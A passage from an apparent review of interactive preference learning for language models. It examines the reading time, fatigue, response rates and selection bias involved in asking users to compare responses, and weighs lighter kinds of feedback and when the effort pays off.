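Developers can also limit what a user's choices can change. A system could discard responses with factual errors before applying the preference vector to the rest. MPG-DPO weighs correctness against four other qualities, so a user's choices can lead it to favour a clearer response over a more correct one. Discarding errors first would prevent the worst of these cases, if the system can recognize the errors.

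Features that seem stylistic can also affect substance. The seven pairs of traits behind PReF's base rewards include formal or informal, humorous or serious, and confident or uncertain. A user who likes confident answers may get a confident answer about a medicine whose effects are in doubt. Leaving out the confidence feature, or fixing its weight for everyone, would probably lower the win rate with such users.

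## What the comparisons demand of the user

A win rate doesn't include the effort users put into the comparisons. Researchers usually report this effort as the number of questions, but that is only part of it. For each question, the user has to read two responses and make a choice that may be hard, and may have to interrupt another task to do so. While the system is still learning, users also see responses that suit them less well than the best one available.

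Pădurean and colleagues report that sessions in the UserAlign trial lasted about 7.5 minutes on average. They paid each participant $1.80, or $14.40 an hour. A session had 10 learning comparisons for food questions or 20 for images, followed by three final ones. The two tasks had equal numbers of participants, so the average session had 18 judgments and took about 25 seconds per judgment, including the time spent on instructions.

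Little of that time can have gone into reading the food suggestions. Most are single sentences of at most 25 words. At 240 words a minute, a common estimate of adult reading speed, a pair of 20-word suggestions takes 10 seconds to read. The rest went into instructions, deciding, clicking and waiting for pages to load.

Simulated users cost far less than human ones, which helps explain why so few studies use people. GPT-4o-mini made all the choices in a simulated food session for about one cent.

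### Why long answers cost more

Many chat answers are much longer than a dinner suggestion. Reading two 300-word responses takes 2.5 minutes, so reading 15 such pairs, the number PReF used to learn each volunteer's preferences, would take 37.5 minutes. If every pair answers a question the user asked, they would have read one response from each pair anyway, so the extra reading takes just under 19 minutes. If the system picks the prompts for a setup session, all 37.5 minutes are extra.

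People often skim, so these figures are probably too high for many users. Skimming also affects what the system learns, because the system records a choice as a judgment of the whole text even when the user has read only the first paragraph of each answer.

UserAlign reduces the reading by showing its current favourite in every pair. As long as the favourite stays the same, only one of the two responses is new. At 300 words per response, ten comparisons could then involve 11 different responses and take about 14 minutes to read, compared with 25 minutes for ten entirely new pairs. The user still has to remember the favourite or look at it again.

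For short responses, a plain list may be quicker still. Reading 20 dinner suggestions takes less than two minutes, whereas ten comparisons at 25 seconds each take more than four. Pădurean and colleagues argue that picking from a list becomes impractical as the list grows. That is surely true of their pool of 1,000 suggestions, which takes about 83 minutes to read, but they did not time anyone choosing from a list of 20.

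### Why the number of questions is a poor measure

In their overview of personalization methods, Pădurean and colleagues rate the load that each method places on the user as low or high. They rate it low for methods in which users write down their preferences or set weights, and high for four methods that ask for comparisons, including AMPLe. UserAlign also asks for comparisons, but they rate its load low, presumably because it needs few of them.

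These ratings seem to reflect the amount of interaction, not how demanding it is. The same paper describes writing down one's preferences as cognitively demanding, yet gives a low load rating to methods that require it. AMPLe's high rating is also debatable, since in simulation its estimates were fairly accurate after ten answers. The ratings don't come from measurements of people using the methods.

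Counting questions can even make the more demanding of two methods look easier. Comparing 20 pairs of 20-word suggestions means reading 800 words, while comparing five pairs of 300-word answers means reading 3,000. Extra minutes per user would be a better measure, and researchers could easily record them in any trial with people.

### Hard choices and tired users

Oh and colleagues use comparisons because people find them easier than stating their preferences precisely. However, some selection rules tend to pick pairs that the user likes almost equally, so the user answers fewer but harder questions. Neither the AMPLe nor the UserAlign experiments measured whether people take longer over selected pairs than over random ones.

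A comparison can also have no good answer. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one ChatGPT user complains about having to choose between two responses that differed only in a capital letter, and between responses that were both wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a click in the second case shows only which response the user found less bad. A third button for choosing neither would save users from struggling over an arbitrary choice and keep a meaningless click out of the data.

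Factors other than content can influence which response a user chooses. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a chat service that periodically asks users to compare a response from their current model with one from another, randomly selected model. Scale AI adjusts its model rankings for response length, formatting and loading time. A personalized system may need similar adjustments, because a user in a hurry might click on whichever response finishes loading first.

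Researchers mention fatigue more often than they measure it. Oh and colleagues give it as a reason to ask few questions. Pădurean and colleagues limited their trial to 10 or 20 learning comparisons to keep the cognitive load manageable. Neither paper reports whether people's later answers were less reliable than their earlier ones. In the UserAlign trial, win rates were still rising between the halfway point and the end, so the later answers were useful on balance, though people could still have answered them less carefully than the first few.

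Even a moderate loss of attention would make a user's answers much less informative. Suppose a system has to distinguish two equally likely kinds of user, and each kind picks the response that suits them 88% of the time. One answer then provides 0.47 bits of information. If a tired user clicks at random on 30% of comparisons, the 88% falls to 77% and an answer provides only 0.22 bits. The user would have to answer more than twice as many questions to provide the same information, which would tire them further.

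Researchers could test for this by showing the same pairs to some participants early in a session and to others late, then checking which answers better predict the participants' final choices. They could also ask participants directly, using a questionnaire like the one in *Feedback by Design* (2026). That study tests interface aids meant to lower four barriers to giving feedback to conversational agents, and participants rate their experience on 5-point scales afterwards.

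### How often people answer

Users of a deployed assistant can ignore requests to compare responses, whereas participants in a paid trial answer every one. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses and asks which the user prefers, and Google AI Studio occasionally does the same, according to Google's *feedback policies*. How often users answer matters most here, but neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published that rate.

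Complaints show why some people don't answer. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a ChatGPT user objects to testing the product for free and reports deleting the chat whenever a request to choose a response appears. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, another user who wants to help says that the requests interrupt detailed work and that the side-by-side layout cuts off long answers. People who write such posts are probably more annoyed than most users, so the posts suggest reasons for refusing but don't show how common refusal is.

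The closest measurements are of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, for nine weeks. They had about 6,300 conversations with roughly 36,000 turns, and rated only about 200 turns (0.6%), spread over 2% of the conversations. At that rate, the average user would need more than three years to give ten ratings. Users probably answer a side-by-side request more often than they remember to press a button, but the low rate gives reason to doubt that everyone will supply ten comparisons.

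People give much more feedback when they have agreed to. In a small trial described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), participants submitted feedback 96 times over 111 conversations (86.5%). This is not a true response rate and may understate how reliably they answered, because they gave feedback once per completed analysis, which could span several conversations. They were also recruited and followed a procedure, so they were more like the volunteers in PReF's trial than ordinary users.

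Many people have given feedback at some point, even if they rarely do. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey of 526 people about feedback features, with ChatGPT as its case study. About 400 (76%) had used the thumbs buttons at least once, 152 had written a comment, and about 331 had given feedback after asking ChatGPT to regenerate a response. Regeneration is a promising occasion for comparisons because the user already has two responses to the same prompt and has chosen to look at both.

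### Who is left out

Users who answer comparison requests may differ from those who don't in the preferences the system is trying to learn. Suppose half of all users are in a hurry and pick the briefer response 90% of the time, while the other half pick it 40% of the time. If everyone answered, the briefer response would win 65% of comparisons. But if hurried users answer 2% of requests and the others answer 10%, one recorded comparison in six comes from a hurried user, and the briefer response wins 48% of the recorded comparisons.

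A system that learns a shared prior from these records would start with a poor guess about hurried users, who would also be the least likely to correct it because they answer so few questions. People who read slowly, read in a second language or hear the answers one after the other through a screen reader may also be missing from the records, because each comparison takes them longer.

Selection also affects which responses a user's feedback covers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Claude, cautions that people may be more likely to rate responses that were notably helpful or notably problematic. A user's record for personalization would then contain their strongest reactions but little about the ordinary answers they usually receive.

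### Lighter kinds of feedback

Comparisons are only one way to find out what a user likes. Other kinds of feedback require different amounts of effort and give different information:

| Feedback | Extra effort for the user | What the system learns | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Reading a second response and choosing | Which of two responses suits the user better | The reason, and whether either is good |
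| Written preference | Writing a few sentences, usually once | Whatever the user can put into words | Tastes the user can't describe |
| Edit | None, if the user needed to revise the text anyway | The exact change the user made | Whether it reflects a lasting taste or this one task |
| Rating | One click | Whether a response was good or bad | What was good or bad about it |
| Follow-up message | None | Often, what the user wanted changed | Whether the message corrects the response or moves on |

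Instead of comparing responses, users could write down their preferences. In Shenfeld and colleagues' PRISM simulation, described earlier, responses guided by participants' own written instructions beat unpersonalized responses in 61.9% of comparisons. PReF's responses beat them in 76.7% after five answers and 80.2% after ten.

The models in PRISM were told to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer. Reading five pairs of these answers takes about two minutes, perhaps as long as writing a careful instruction, so the difference in effort may be small. With 300-word answers, reading five pairs would take 12.5 minutes.

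The result may also understate how well a written preference can work. The participants wrote their instructions before the conversations and did not revise them after seeing how a model followed them. The test used Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, and a stronger one might have made better use of the same instructions. A language model also made the choices that PReF learned from and judged the results, so PReF may have benefited from learning that model's tendencies. In T-POP's tests, where a single word described the preference, putting that word in the prompt worked nearly as well as learning from comparisons.

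A system could use a written instruction to set its initial belief about the user, then use comparisons to settle what the instruction leaves open, such as how much detail counts as "concise". The system in *From Weights to Words* (2026) instead states its guesses about the user's preferences in plain language during the comparisons, and the user confirms or removes each one. The confirmed guesses form a prior for the weights. For example, if a user picks a brief, informal answer over a long, formal one, the choice alone doesn't show which quality they preferred. They could confirm the guess that they like brevity and remove the guess that they like informality. The user has to read a few more words but may need fewer comparisons.

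Edits suit tasks in which the user needs the text itself, such as an email or a summary. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues argue in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* that comparisons rarely occur in practice because an assistant normally gives one response, whereas people often revise that response before using it. In their example, a user turns a paragraph about the history of farming into bullet points and cuts some words. Their system infers a preference from such edits and uses it for later responses.

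Gao and colleagues treat each edit both as feedback and as work for the user. They measure that work by edit distance, which is how much the user changed the system's response, and aim to minimise the total over all rounds. A system that learns well therefore leaves the user less to edit over time. They also acknowledge that an edit can have several explanations. The user in the farming example may like bullet points in every summary, or may have needed them for one slide. Some users also have no reason to edit, such as someone who asks about compound interest to understand it.

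The one advantage of a rating over a comparison is that a user can mark both responses to a prompt as bad. But a rating doesn't show what would have been better, and Cider Chat's figures suggest that most users rarely give one.

Ordinary conversation contains much more feedback. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found it in 485 of 1,000 multi-turn conversations from WildChat and 454 of 1,000 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, two collections of chats with language models. These shares apply only to multi-turn conversations, because a user can't react until after the first response. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, conversations with feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for all conversations.

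*UPSHIFT* (2026) uses a user's follow-up messages to adapt a model to that user without changing its weights. It assumes that when a follow-up message contains feedback, the next response will on average satisfy the user more than the last one did. The two responses then work much like a comparison in which the new one is probably preferred, but the user doesn't have to compare them. The assumption can fail in individual cases because the model may misunderstand the feedback, the user may change their mind, or the message may continue the task without criticizing the answer, as when a user follows a question about compound interest with "Now do the same for a mortgage."

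Conversation also gives an uneven picture of what people like. In *Reading Between the Lines*, users expressed negative feelings more readily than positive ones, perhaps because complaining can get them a better answer and giving thanks can't. A user who says nothing may be satisfied or may have given up.

### When the effort pays

Answering questions is worthwhile if the later benefit exceeds the time spent. Suppose a user answers n comparisons that each take c extra minutes. Their preferences then carry over to a share q of later requests, and each of those saves them g minutes, for example because they don't have to ask for a shorter version. The number of later requests needed to recover the time is

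n × c / (q × g)

If a user spends 2.5 minutes on each of 15 comparisons, and this saves half a minute on half of their later requests, they need 150 requests to make up the time. Someone who makes five requests a day reaches that number in a month, but someone who makes one a week needs almost three years, and their preferences may have changed by then. If each comparison takes 25 seconds, 25 requests are enough. The formula is only a rough guide because better answers are also valuable when they save no time.

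UserAlign's choice applies to one prompt, so the user benefits from only one response. Seven minutes may be reasonable for choosing the picture on a wedding invitation, but few people would spend that long choosing a dinner suggestion. In either case, seeing worse responses along the way adds little to the user's burden. It matters more in the tutoring sessions of Puech and colleagues, where students rely on the answers while the system is still learning.

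### Stopping early and asking less often

The first few comparisons usually help the most. In PReF's simulation on PRISM, five answers raised the win rate to 27 points above an even split, and the next five added only 3.5 points while taking as long to answer. In the simulated dinner task, UserAlign's strictest stopping rule required almost eight more questions than a looser one without improving the win rate. At 25 seconds each, those questions would take a person more than three minutes.

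A system can also skip a question when no answer would change the response the user gets. Everyone who asks for the capital of Australia, for example, probably wants much the same response, so the system has no reason to interrupt them.

Whether a user's choice can change the system's responses depends on the probability the system already assigns to each type of user. Suppose the user is either type A from the earlier examples, who likes brevity, or type C, who dislikes it. Each picks the response that suits them 88% of the time, and a response of the wrong length is 2 points worse. If the system assigns a 95% probability to type A, it will give brief responses. If the user then picks a long response, that probability falls only to 72%, so the system still gives brief responses. Picking a brief response would raise the probability, so neither choice changes the output.

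If the system is 80% sure of A, one comparison can change its behavior. When the user picks the long response, the system's belief in A falls to 35% and it switches to long answers. Averaged over both choices the user could make, the comparison reduces the expected loss from 0.40 to 0.24 points per response. A developer can weigh that 0.16-point gain on every later response to which the preference applies against the burden of asking.

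This rule considers only one question at a time. A user who is really a C would need to pick the long response twice to change the conclusion of a system that began 95% sure otherwise, but under the rule the system would never ask. An occasional comparison outside the rule, or attention to ordinary complaints, would give that user a chance to correct the system.

### Letting users see whether their feedback helped

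People may be more willing to compare responses if they can see a benefit. The side-by-side requests in ChatGPT and Google AI Studio help the companies improve their products, but the user who answers may notice no difference. In the survey of 526 people, apparently only 17 of the 152 who had written feedback had ever received a follow-up. Interactive preference learning has an advantage here because the person who makes the comparisons should also get better answers.

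But users can't easily judge whether a system has improved. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this problem with 280 participants, using a game-playing agent rather than a language model. The agent moved around a grid, gaining or losing points for balls of different colours and losing points for entering lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched it play and marked the moves they would have made differently. The system then proposed replacing the agent's policy with whichever of a set of already trained policies agreed most with all the corrections so far.

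Updates often improved the policy, but not always. In a control group that received every update automatically, the new policy scored higher than the old one in 74% of comparisons on the board the participant had corrected, but in only 65% when Solomon and colleagues averaged scores over 18 boards.

The other participants watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which one to keep. Some saw them on the board they had just corrected, others on a random board, and others on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, participants who saw the corrected board kept the better policy only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw the board with the largest difference. Those who saw the corrected board did worse than guessing, probably because an update can improve the agent on that board but make it worse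 on others.

Participants did not notice this weakness. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, and those who saw the corrected board felt more strongly that they could see how their feedback had changed the agent. If the researchers had only asked people which demonstration was more helpful, they would have missed the problem.

Users of language models could make a similar mistake. A user who has picked brief answers about compound interest may like the next brief answer on the same subject and conclude that the system has improved. To test whether the change also helps on other subjects, the system could show the user its old and new answers to a question about mortgage terms, where a short answer may leave out a penalty for early repayment.

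Finding the most revealing prompt would be harder than finding the most revealing board in the game. Solomon and colleagues used the game's scoring to find the board with the largest difference, but a preference-learning system has only its estimate of what the user likes. If that estimate is wrong, the system may also choose the wrong prompts. It is safer to choose prompts on which the old and new responses differ most in content, whatever the estimate predicts. Showing only these prompts would make the change look larger than it usually is, so the user should also see a typical one.

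Each check is another comparison and requires as much reading as any other. But the system can learn from the answer. If the user prefers the unadapted model's response when the question is of a new kind, that is evidence an ordinary session might never produce. An option to return to the unadapted model would let the user act on that preference without making more comparisons.
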